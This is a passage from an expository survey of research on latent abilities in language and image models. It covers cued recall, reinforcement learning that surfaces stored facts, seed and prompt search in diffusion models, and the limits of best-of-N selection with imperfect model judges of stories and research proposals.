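People who cannot think of a name often remember it when they hear how it starts. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a similar cue on 16 open models by putting the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and letting greedy decoding complete it. They left out single-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer. On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For Llama-3.1 8B, it corrected 46 per cent of about 4,600 errors and turned 5.5 per cent of the model's right answers wrong.

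This gain depends on giving the model the right start to its reply. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama-3.1, a general opening such as "my answer is" made almost no difference, and a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points.

However, giving a model the right start also gives it information about the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. For 43 per cent of Llama-3.1 8B's errors, the correct start was already among the model's likely first tokens, and the cue only selected it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that correct answers are often among the high-probability candidates when a model outputs something else, and that prompts which allow "unsure" as an answer can suppress these correct answers.

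For the other 57 per cent of errors, the correct start was not among the tokens that made up the top 95 per cent of the probability. Its probability was therefore at most 5 per cent, so the cue supplied at least log₂(20), or about 4.3, bits of information. The cue corrected 40 per cent of these errors, but some of that success must come from this information rather than from the model's memory.

To separate the two, Sok and colleagues added a further control. They paired questions from this second group that had the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and gave the model each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's. They then compared the two continuations in cases where the model had originally given both tokens similar probabilities. For the Olympics question, this would be like comparing "P" with "L" for London. If a cue only narrowed the options,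 the model should be equally confident in continuing from either token. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token on 60 to 67 per cent of the questions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

This is good evidence of recognition, but only on a minority of questions. Models would produce the same figures if they recognised the right start on a fifth to a third of the questions and were equally likely to favour either start on the rest. Some of the recognition may also be partial. If a question asks for a French painter, a model that has not stored the painter's name could still favour the right start because it is typical of French names.

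Written reasoning can test whether a model is able to produce the answer without a cue. In 16 sampled attempts with reasoning, Llama-3.1 8B reached the right answer at least once for 77 per cent of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. So for most of the errors the cue had corrected, the model could also produce the answer without being given part of it. A person would still need a way to tell which of the 16 attempts was right.

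The model's own confidence does not solve that problem. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and used its own scores to choose among the results, but this helped little. The model usually continued the correct start more confidently than most alternatives, but less confidently than the wrong start it had originally preferred.

### Making suppressed facts easier to sample

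Training might make a model more likely to state a fact that it already stores but rarely produces. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* by using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, to train models on short factual questions. The models had to answer without written reasoning and were rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

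| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on correct answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 34.1 |

The average relative gain across datasets was about 27 per cent. The training questions covered different facts, so the additional correct answers, apart from better guesses, must have come from the original weights. Learning what kind of answer the test expects probably explains little of the gain, because fine-tuning on correct answers would also teach that and hardly helped.

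Before training, Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each test question. Where none of the 128 was correct, the trained models still gave the right answer with greedy decoding 6 to 13 per cent of the time. These answers need not have been very improbable before training, because an answer with a probability of 1 per cent would be missing from 128 samples 28 per cent of the time. After training, one or two samples were as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 had been before. At 256 samples, the difference between the models before and after training was much smaller. As in mathematics, where pass@k curves often converge or cross, training mainly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

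The most useful training questions were those whose answers had never appeared in the 128 samples. They made up about 18 per cent of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83 per cent of the full gain. Some of their answers turned up occasionally during the many attempts made in training, and rewarding them made them more likely. Training brought no consistent gain on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the models began at about 4 to 5 per cent, probably because correct answers appeared too rarely to earn many rewards. These results also do not show that training can bring out the answers in *Inside-Out* that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, since Yang and colleagues drew at most 256 samples per question.

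### Why a fact is an easier case than a poem

All these experiments depend on a short answer that the researchers already know. They could add it to a list of candidates, supply its first token or reward the model for producing it. Calderon and colleagues could also test encoding because each fact had a source text that the model had probably seen in training. A new poem has no source text for the model to reproduce and no correct first token. Even if someone had a particular good poem in mind, supplying a first word such as "The" would do little to narrow the possibilities.

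People also agree on whether an answer about someone's spouse is correct, so a probe can learn from reliable labels. A probe for good poems would instead learn the taste of whoever rated its training examples. Even if it could pick out good poems, that would not show that the model could write them, since the ability to judge open-ended work does not always come with the ability to produce it.

When a model can recognise a fact but not recall it, a program can often find the fact by scoring every possible answer. If a probe reliably ranks the right record label first, the program can score every label in a database, perhaps 10,000 of them, and return the top one without the model having to generate the name. This doesn't work for poems, because there is no list of possible poems and there are too many 300-token texts to score, so someone or something has to write a good poem before a judge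 can recognise it.

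## Image generators: unreachable concepts and better starting noise

Pictures are harder to judge than factual answers but easier to judge than poems. Nobody can list and score every possible picture of a purple dog, but people mostly agree on whether a given picture shows one. Researchers can therefore test whether an image generator can draw something that ordinary prompts fail to produce, and how much its pictures improve when someone tries many seeds. Testing whether the pictures are good art is much harder.

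### Concepts that ordinary prompts do not reach

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on pictures simple enough for the researchers to control every property. Each picture is 32 pixels square and shows one circle or triangle, large or small and red or blue, at a random position. In the main experiment, the training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. The prompt was a short list of numbers that specified size and colour.

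To draw a small blue circle, the model had to combine a size and a colour that it had never seen together. Early in training, it got only one of them right. If the two sizes differed more visibly than the two colours, for example, a request for a small blue circle produced a small red one. Later, the outputs shifted quite suddenly towards the right combination. Park and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training and tried three ways of asking each copy for small blue circles, in five runs.

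| Way of asking | What it changes | When it began to work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Nothing | About 8,000 training steps in some runs, never in others |
| Exaggerated prompt | The colour in the prompt, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) in red, green and blue | About 6,000 steps, consistently |
| Direct change to internal values | Adds or subtracts the component for a concept, such as "blue", inside the network | About 6,000 steps, consistently |

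Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to vary size and colour separately, and only then learns to connect the prompt to this ability. To check this, they replaced the prompt-processing part of copies from earlier in training with the same part from a fully trained copy. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods.

The exaggerated prompt changes only three numbers, so it supplies very little information. It also failed before about 6,000 steps, which shows that it cannot make every network produce small blue circles. When all three methods fail on an early copy, that is decent evidence that the copy lacks the ability.

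Incomplete captions make the gap wider. In another experiment, the model trained on red triangles and on red and blue circles, with the colour left out of half the captions for red triangles, and then had to draw blue triangles. Exaggerated prompts reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. Park and colleagues compare this to a large generator that drew a red strawberry when they asked for a yellow one. Captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red, so a model may learn redness as part of what "strawberry" means. However, the experiment does not show that the large generator could have drawn a yellow strawberry.

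Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. When the training set had no women in hats, ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat still failed after 2 million steps, mostly producing women without hats. Changing internal values directly began to work at about 500,000 steps. But classifiers judged the pictures, and if they were trained on the same photographs as the generator, as in the main experiment, they had no examples of women in hats either. That hardly matters for coloured circles, but it makes the result for faces less certain. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their concepts are simple, whereas real ones often involve relations between objects, such as one riding another.

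### Searching for a new word

Textual inversion applies a similar idea to a large generator by searching for an input that nobody could type. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, started with three to five photographs of an object, such as someone's teapot, and a frozen text-to-image model with 1.4 billion weights. They added an invented word, S, to the vocabulary and searched for a vector v to represent it in prompts such as "A photo of S". The search minimises the average of

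‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²,

where z_t is one of the photographs (in compressed form) with noise ε added, t sets the amount of noise, c(v) is the prompt in numerical form, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. Ordinary training minimises the same error by changing the weights. Here only v changes, over 5,000 steps that take about two hours.

The invented word can then be used in new prompts, such as "An oil painting of S". It also captures an object better than a description does. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe each object in up to 12 or 30 words, well enough for an artist to recreate it. Prompts based on these descriptions produced pictures that looked less like the object than those made with the invented word, and that followed the rest of the prompt less well.

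The search supplies part of the result, because the weights cannot contain the pattern on a private teapot. Those details must come from the photographs by way of v. A single vector can hold that much information, as *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* found with text. The model supplies what the photographs leave out, such as how the teapot would look in an oil painting or on a beach.

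The balance between the two depends on how far v is from the vectors of real words. When Gal and colleagues let it move further away, the pictures looked more like the object but followed the rest of the prompt much less. A vector close to real words probably relies mostly on concepts the model already has, while a distant one contains more information from the photographs.

Sometimes the vector mainly changes which images the model tends to draw. The model tended to draw a narrow range of people for the word "doctor", so Gal and colleagues learned a replacement word from a small, more varied set of pictures. The doctors it drew then varied more in apparent gender and ethnicity. The model could presumably already draw all of these people, whereas the search had to supply the teapot's design.

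The method often fails to reproduce an object's precise shape and is poor at placing two learned objects side by side. The published examples look better than a typical output because Gal and colleagues usually picked the best of 16 pictures by hand.

### Why some seeds give better pictures

The same prompt can give a good picture from one seed and a bad one from another, because the starting noise influences the layout. The first denoising steps largely fix the coarse features, as Guimarães and Perona (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*. Later steps add detail, so if the noise leads towards a layout with room for only one animal, they are unlikely to fit in a second.

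In *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026) looked for early signs of a bad seed. At each position in the picture, the network computes an attention weight for every word in the prompt, which determines how much that word affects that position. They generated pictures from 100 seeds using the prompt "A playful kitten chasing a colorful butterfly in a wildflower meadow". The seeds that gave the best pictures had more weight on "kitten" from the first steps. The worst seed had too much weight on "chasing", and the kitten's legs came out distorted, apparently to fit the action.

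They used this pattern as a filter, running the first few steps for many seeds and then finishing only those with the most weight on the main nouns. This took 73 runs of the network per finished picture, compared with 50 for a random seed. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the filter raised the average score on one set of prompts from 0.01 to 0.28 on ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. For the newer Hunyuan DiT, the score stayed at 0.81. Bad seeds still cause mistakes in newer models, but Zhang and colleagues note that the pictures look so convincing that people can easily miss the mistakes.

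### Searching with an outside judge

Extra denoising steps stop helping after a few dozen, so in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the computation to try more samples of starting noise. Their simplest method, best-of-N, generates a picture from each of N random seeds and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. They tested it with the generator FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, with enough computation for 96 candidates per prompt.

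They tried three scores for selecting pictures. An aesthetic predictor estimates how people would rate a picture's visual quality, CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward covers both to some extent. A fourth method averaged each candidate's rank under the three scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the selection, then graded the chosen pictures out of 100.

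| Chosen by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each judge's own score naturally rises when it is used to choose the pictures, so the other columns are better evidence. Choosing by average rank raised Gemini's grade by almost four points. The model's weights did not change, and all 96 seeds were ordinary random ones, so these better pictures were latent outputs that took about 96 samples to find.

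Ma and colleagues also tried local search, which starts from one array of noise, makes a few slightly different versions, generates a picture from each, and continues from the version with the best score. Another method, branching, adds fresh noise to several half-finished pictures, denoises them a little further, and keeps the most promising. When the methods used the same amount of computation and the average-rank judge, Gemini graded the results 87.25 for local search and 86.84 for branching, both slightly below best-of-N. Both methods stay close to where they start, so a poor starting point limits them, while best-of-N tries completely different layouts.

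Search can also make up for a model's smaller size. PixArt-Σ with search received a grade of 85.62, compared with 84.29 for FLUX without search, while using about a tenth of the computation that FLUX needs for one picture. The two scored equally on CLIPScore and ImageReward, however. A single picture from each would therefore have given a poor idea of what the smaller generator could do.

### Searching without an outside judge

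Running a second model as a judge takes memory that many home computers lack. In *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2025) tested whether a generator's own attention weights could replace the judge. They used existing methods that compute a loss from these weights. The loss is low when each object in the prompt receives enough attention and the objects do not overlap. The prompts named two things, such as a bear and a balloon, and GPT-4o checked whether both were present, recognisable and separate.

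The gains levelled off after about ten calculations of the loss. For prompts naming two animals, the best method for Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the score from 52.6 to 86.4 per cent with ten calculations, 86.9 with 50 and 88.2 with 300. For two objects, the score rose from 55.5 to 81.5 per cent with ten and was still only 82.1 with 300. The methods also adjust the noise or the half-finished picture to direct attention to both things, so selection alone does not explain the large initial gain.

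The limit is probably in how the pictures are scored, not in the generator. If a lower loss always meant a better picture, trying more noise would keep helping, as it did when Ma and colleagues expanded their search using external scoring methods. Attention weights can show that the balloon is getting too little attention, but once both objects get enough, the weights are a poor guide to which picture is better. The comparison with Ma and colleagues is rough because the two studies used different generators and prompts.

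Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, built a judge that reads the hidden states of a one-step image generator, so it doesn't need each candidate to be turned into a finished picture and encoded again. It cut the combined time for generating and judging by 63.3 per cent compared with a standard judge. With the same computation budget, it improved the score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for, by 2.7 per cent.

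### Discarding weak candidates early

Best-of-N wastes computation by finishing pictures that have already gone wrong. At every step, the network's estimate of the noise also gives a rough guess at the finished picture, so a judge can score candidates long before they are complete. Guimarães and Perona start with eight seeds, keep the best four a quarter of the way through, and keep the best two from halfway. The total computation is

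8 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 4

full pictures' worth, so this method considers eight seeds for the price of four.

They used ImageReward as the judge and had 249 people rate the results on GenEval's 553 prompts. Three people saw each picture and answered "Does the image align with the prompt?" The table gives the percentage of pictures for which most raters said yes.

| Generator | One random seed | Best of four | Early pruning |
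|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43.1 | 59.4 | 62.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.1 | 68.2 | 71.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 84.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from trying several seeds. Early pruning adds one to three points over best-of-four. With 553 pictures per method, each difference could be due to chance, although pruning did better with all three generators. The newest generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, gained least, partly because it had fewer failures to correct. Best-of-four also removed a smaller share of its failures, about 20 per cent compared with about 30 per cent for the two older generators.

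Trying four seeds helps less than the success rate for one seed would suggest. If every prompt had the same 43.1 per cent chance of success with Stable Diffusion 1.5, at least one of four pictures would match about 90 per cent of the time. When ImageReward chose among four pictures, the success rate was only 59.4 per cent. Some prompts probably fail with nearly every seed, and ImageReward sometimes passes over a picture that matches. The published scores don't separate these two effects, but if some prompts do fail with nearly every seed, matching pictures for them are far harder to reach than the average suggests.

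Rewording the prompt can help about as much as changing the starting noise. Guimarães and Perona had ChatGPT write several versions of each prompt and kept the seed fixed. Choosing the best of four versions raised Stable Diffusion XL's GenEval score from 0.501 to 0.598, while choosing the best of four seeds raised it from 0.529 to 0.629. Search still helped after fine-tuning on human preferences. Fine-tuning alone raised Stable Diffusion XL's score to 0.581, search by pruning alone raised it to 0.645, and the two together raised it to 0.667.

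### Why the existence of a suitable noise proves little

Some seeds give better pictures than others, but the existence of a suitable noise for a picture is not enough to show that a generator holds it. By that standard, the generator would hold nearly everything, because researchers can run the diffusion process backwards from a photograph, a procedure called inversion, to find noise from which the generator will rebuild it.

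Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, made inversion exact by keeping two copies of the half-finished picture, x and y, and using each to update the other. Leaving out a small averaging step, one step of generation is

x_{t−1} = a·x_t + b·ε(y_t)
y_{t−1} = a·y_t + b·ε(x_{t−1}),

where a and b are known numbers and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. To reverse the step, the program first computes

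y_t = (y_{t−1} − b·ε(x_{t−1})) / a,

and then recovers x_t in the same way. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, they rebuilt 5,000 photographs with a mean squared error of 0.015. Simply compressing and decompressing the photographs with the generator's autoencoder, without any diffusion, gives the same error.

The algebra works for any function ε, so even an untrained network would have a starting noise for every photograph, apart from rounding errors. Exact reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a generator has learned anything about what the photograph shows.

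In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a simpler form of inversion on a model trained only on pictures of dogs. The model rebuilt pictures of human faces, churches, bedrooms and galaxies with average errors of 0.067 to 0.074, compared with 0.073 for dogs. Yet it produces only dogs when it starts from ordinary random noise. A simple classifier could tell whether noise had been recovered from pictures of dogs or of the other subjects at least 97 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues needed 1,000 existing pictures of galaxies to find noise from which the model would produce new ones, and astrophysicists rated the results 2.88 out of 5 on average.

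Recovered noise often contains visible traces of the picture. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) measured the strongest correlations between nearby values. For Stable Diffusion XL, these averaged 0.036 in random noise, 0.155 in recovered noise and 0.637 in the pictures. Smooth areas such as sky left especially clear traces. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) reports that noise recovered from sketches varies much less than ordinary noise, while noise recovered from photographs stays close to normal. But recovered noise can look ordinary and still encode a picture. When Staniszewski and colleagues replaced the first steps of inversion with ordinary added noise, the correlations largely disappeared and the reconstructions were no worse.

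Image compression gives a way to count the information in a choice of noise. Some samplers add fresh random noise at every step, but Ohayon, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Image Generation with Denoising Diffusion Codebook Models*, take the noise for each step from a fixed, numbered list. Random choices from the list give ordinary pictures. If a program chooses the noise that best matches a given photograph at each step, the generator produces an approximate copy of the photograph, and the list numbers of the chosen noise serve as a compressed file.

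*Turbo-DDCM* (2025) discusses a version with 1,000 steps and 16,384 items to choose from at each. One choice takes log₂(16,384) = 14 bits, so a whole picture takes about 14,000 bits. Random choices would match all of them with a probability of about 10^-4214. By comparison, picking the best of 96 seeds supplies at most log₂(96), or about 6.6 bits. The program can make the right choices only because it has the target. *Zero-shot diffusion image compression with sectioned codebooks and one channel code* (2026) explains that in *Turbo-DDCM*'s own, faster method, the program subtracts the generator's current guess from the target and picks the noise that best matches the difference.

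The generator does contribute to these copies. *Lossy Compression with Pretrained Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that Stable Diffusion and Flux can compete with programs designed for compression, because they have learned what pictures usually look like and the file only has to store the rest. The number of bits a generator needs to rebuild a picture is therefore better evidence of what it has learned than whether it can rebuild the picture at all.

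Failed reconstructions were better evidence of what some older generators could not produce. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) tried to rebuild photographs with a generator trained on bedrooms. A dining table with a white cloth came out looking like a bed with a white sheet, apparently because the generator had no way to represent the table. But *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) rebuilt churches, cats and bedrooms with a generator trained only on faces, by also controlling its noise inputs. With enough numbers to adjust, a generator can produce almost any picture, so the test no longer shows what the generator is missing.

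### Better agreement with the prompt and better art

There is good evidence that search finds pictures closer to the prompt. People can judge, yes or no, whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, and detection programs can check its objects and colours. In Guimarães and Perona's study, the older generators made large gains on both kinds of test with as few as four seeds.

Searching for more beautiful images can make them match the prompt less closely. Ma and colleagues used 1,800 prompts that specify details such as colours, shapes and textures, with enough computation for 64 candidates each. Choosing by ImageReward raised the score for correct textures from 0.63 to 0.74, while choosing by the aesthetic predictor lowered it to 0.58. The predictor often gives high scores to heavily stylised pictures that depart from the prompt. These pictures are not necessarily worse as art, but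 a higher score does not show that they are better, because search can also exploit flaws in the scoring model.

The other ratings do not settle whether the pictures improved in ways other than matching their prompts. Gemini's grade in Ma and colleagues' main test averages five qualities, including originality, emotional resonance and accuracy to the prompt, so the average could rise four points because pictures showed the right number of cats. Guimarães and Perona's human raters judged only agreement with the prompt, which a dull picture can match perfectly.

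Early pruning may also help less with art. A judge can see from a rough early guess whether there are two animals, but brushwork, texture and facial expression appear late. For this reason, Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains when quality depends on fine detail. Finishing every candidate avoids the problem but takes more compute, and someone still has to decide which picture is best. A fair test would show people the selected pictures alongside random ones for the same prompts, without revealing the prompts, and ask which they would rather keep.

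## Choosing the best of many outputs when nothing can check them

A thousand poems or pictures from a model may include a superb one, but that helps only if someone or something can pick it out. With a reliable checker, drawing more samples can only help. When a judge has to choose instead, the value of a search depends on how much the outputs vary and how well the judge can tell them apart.

### What the best of N is worth

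Suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let m_N be the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. A perfect judge who picks the best of N outputs gets an expected quality of μ + σ·m_N. If a judge's scores have a correlation of r with true quality, and both are normal, the expected quality of the judge's choice is

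μ + r·σ·m_N.

The table gives the expected gain over an average output, in standard deviations. The last column gives roughly how many outputs a perfect judge would need in order to match the judge with r = 0.5.

| Outputs drawn | Perfect judge | Judge with r = 0.5 | Outputs a perfect judge would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 12 |
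| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 23 |

A judge with r = 0.5 who reads 1,000 poems does about as well as a perfect judge who reads 12. Improving the judging therefore often helps more than generating more outputs. If three judges each have r = 0.5 and make independent errors, their average score has r = 0.71, and the gain from 1,000 outputs rises from 1.62 to 2.29. One of these judges alone would gain only 1.93 from 10,000 outputs. Averaging helps less when the judges make the same mistakes, as models trained on similar data may.

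The r in this formula is the correlation among outputs for the same prompt. A judge that easily separates prose from gibberish may still have an r near zero among a thousand competent poems. Zenn and Geiping found something similar with probability as the judge. It predicted correctness fairly well across questions, but usually poorly among answers to the same question.

The gains also depend on the tails of the distribution. If quality is spread evenly between a worst and a best possible value, even a perfect judge gains 1.70 standard deviations from 100 outputs and can never gain more than 1.73. If the upper tail is thicker than a normal distribution's, long searches produce much larger gains. With an exponential distribution, the perfect judge gains 4.2 standard deviations from 100 outputs and 6.5 from 1,000, and each further tenfold increase adds another 2.3. So reading a thousand outputs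 may be worthwhile if a model occasionally writes something far better than usual, but there is little point if they are all variations on one competent story.

### When a search finds the judge's mistakes

The output with the highest score is usually one the judge has overrated. Normally this only reduces the gain from choosing, but if the judge makes rare, large errors, choosing from more outputs can make the result worse.

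Suppose the judge with r = 0.5 also gives top marks to a certain kind of nonsense, which makes up one in 1,000 outputs and has a true quality two standard deviations below average. The expected gain is 0.74 for the best of 10 and 0.94 for the best of 100. For the best of 1,000 it is −0.67, which is worse than picking at random, because the judge picks nonsense 63 per cent of the time. With 10,000 outputs, the judge almost always picks nonsense.

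Ma and colleagues' image search had a milder version of this problem, since choosing pictures with an aesthetic predictor made their textures less accurate. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured a similar effect in short stories. They scored each story's surprise as the average −log(probability) per token according to another model. People often treat a high score as a sign of originality. Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights, wrote several stories for each prompt. The researchers used half of each story's tokens to choose pairs that differed in surprise, then measured the difference on the other half. The difference was 0.260 on the tokens used for choosing and 0.176 on the rest, so about a third of the apparent difference came from the choosing.

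They then took the pair with the widest gap for each of four prompts and rated the stories without knowing which was which. Two of the four more surprising stories scored 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence. One of these describes a clock as a neon display and, a sentence later, as a metal ball. The other two scored 4 and 4.5, and the raters considered the higher-scoring one better and more creative than its partner. Four pairs are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but searching for surprise evidently turns up incoherent stories as well as original ones.

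Even a checker can limit what a search achieves if it sometimes passes wrong answers, as a set of unit tests does when it misses a bug. Suppose a model is right with probability p on each attempt, and the checker passes every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. If someone draws samples until one passes, the chance that this answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

The chance that an accepted answer is right does not depend on the number of attempts. With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, it is 9 per cent. A model that is right 20 per cent of the time does better with a single unchecked attempt. Finding rare solutions therefore requires a very accurate checker. For an accepted answer to be right at least half the time, f can be no larger than about p. If a solution appears once in a million attempts, the checker must pass no more than about one in a million wrong answers.

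### Model judges of stories

People cannot read 10,000 stories for every prompt, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested seven such judges, all with 7 billion weights. These were the base models of the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families and versions from later stages of post-training. They showed each judge two stories labelled A and B and compared the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, averaged over both orders of the stories.

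Before examining the judges' preferences, they tested the judges' competence on 60 pairs, each containing a story and the same story with its words in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story in at least 80 per cent of the pairs. The table gives these percentages. Preference training here means training on pairs of answers in which one is ranked above the other.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
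|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95 | 100 |
| OLMo-2, after fine-tuning | 47 | 97 |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47 | 98 |
| OLMo-2, final version | 48 | 98 |
| Zephyr, base model | 88 | 97 |
| Zephyr, after fine-tuning | 13 | 88 |
| Zephyr, after preference training | 40 | 98 |

Every trained judge failed when asked about creativity, although both base models passed. All seven passed when asked which story was better. The OLMo-2 judges that failed mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. The fine-tuned Zephyr model chose the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". Putting the question in each model's usual chat format made no difference, so the word "creative" itself seems to be the problem.

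Nik Khah and Bahreini mainly tested whether post-training makes a judge prefer predictable writing. They had the judges compare 200 pairs of intact stories and found no clear sign that it does. When they asked which story was better, their upper estimate of the shift toward the more predictable one was about 5 percentage points, even for pairs that differed widely in predictability. A strong bias against originality is therefore unlikely in these models, but the study used only ten story prompts and two small model families, so it provides little evidence about larger judges.

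The check is also very easy to pass. In a real search nearly every candidate is an intact story, and a judge that can reject scrambled words may be unable to tell a good story from an excellent one. When the researchers paired a story with one written for a different prompt, the judges preferred the one that matched the prompt only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Length also affected the judges' preferences, and in the Zephyr family post-training strengthened the preference for longer stories under both questions.

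### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are another kind of open-ended work that no checker can score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart.

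The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference on 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues also collected scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher, and these scores matched the preference 77 per cent of the time.

The 60 per cent may be mostly luck, because it is the highest score among the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested. If every model had guessed at random, each score would have had a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, and the highest of 19 independent scores would have been about 60 per cent on average. There is some evidence that the result is partly real. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more computation for reasoning, and from 46 to 58 per cent when it scored proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same pairs, so the two gains are not independent evidence. All the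 other models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best on general tests of agents, scored close to chance.

Even if the 60 per cent is real, it implies a weak judge. With normal distributions, a judge whose scores have a correlation of r with true quality orders a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This is two-thirds when r = 0.5, and 60 per cent corresponds to r = 0.31. A judge with r = 0.31 would gain about one standard deviation by choosing from 1,000 proposals, roughly what a perfect judge would gain by choosing from four. The conversion from percentages to r is rough, because the pairs in *TASTE* differ more clearly than random ones, which makes r look too high, while mistakes in the researchers' scores make it look too low.

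A search compares proposals written for the same question, and the models seem to have been worse at these comparisons. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60 per cent, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

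People are not reliable judges of typical proposals either. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers' preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent figure is for agreement after discussion, in cases that at least one researcher found clear. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the model wrote little and could not search the web. The objection seems reasonable, so the benchmark may understate how well both people and models can judge proposals.

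A judge can also agree with experts and still be wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured research judgement by results instead. A model designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent carried them out. On eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experimental computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. The 95 per cent interval for its advantage runs from 1.15-fold to 4.37-fold. So a model can choose experiments well when it sees the results and can adjust, but a model judging a thousand untested proposals gets no such feedback.

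### Replies that a model can recognise but does not prefer

A judge can also fail by noticing the right feature and not valuing it. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found this in *DistressBench*, for which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 simulated conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm. For each conversation they also approved a list of things a good reply should do, such as naming a suitable crisis service, and weighted each item by importance. The median model's replies earned 71.4 per cent of the available weight.

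The researchers then tested whether models could tell what their replies lacked. They paired each reply that had missed an item on the list with a reply that included it. The model that had written the original chose the reply it thought was better, without seeing the list. In a separate test, the researchers showed the model the missing item and asked which reply satisfied it. They did this with 22 models and 3,922 missed items.

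For 85.0 per cent of the weight that models had lost, the model could identify which reply included the item but did not rate that reply higher. Only 4.1 per cent involved items that the model could not detect even when told what to look for. A model choosing among its own replies would therefore probably discard many that the clinicians wanted.

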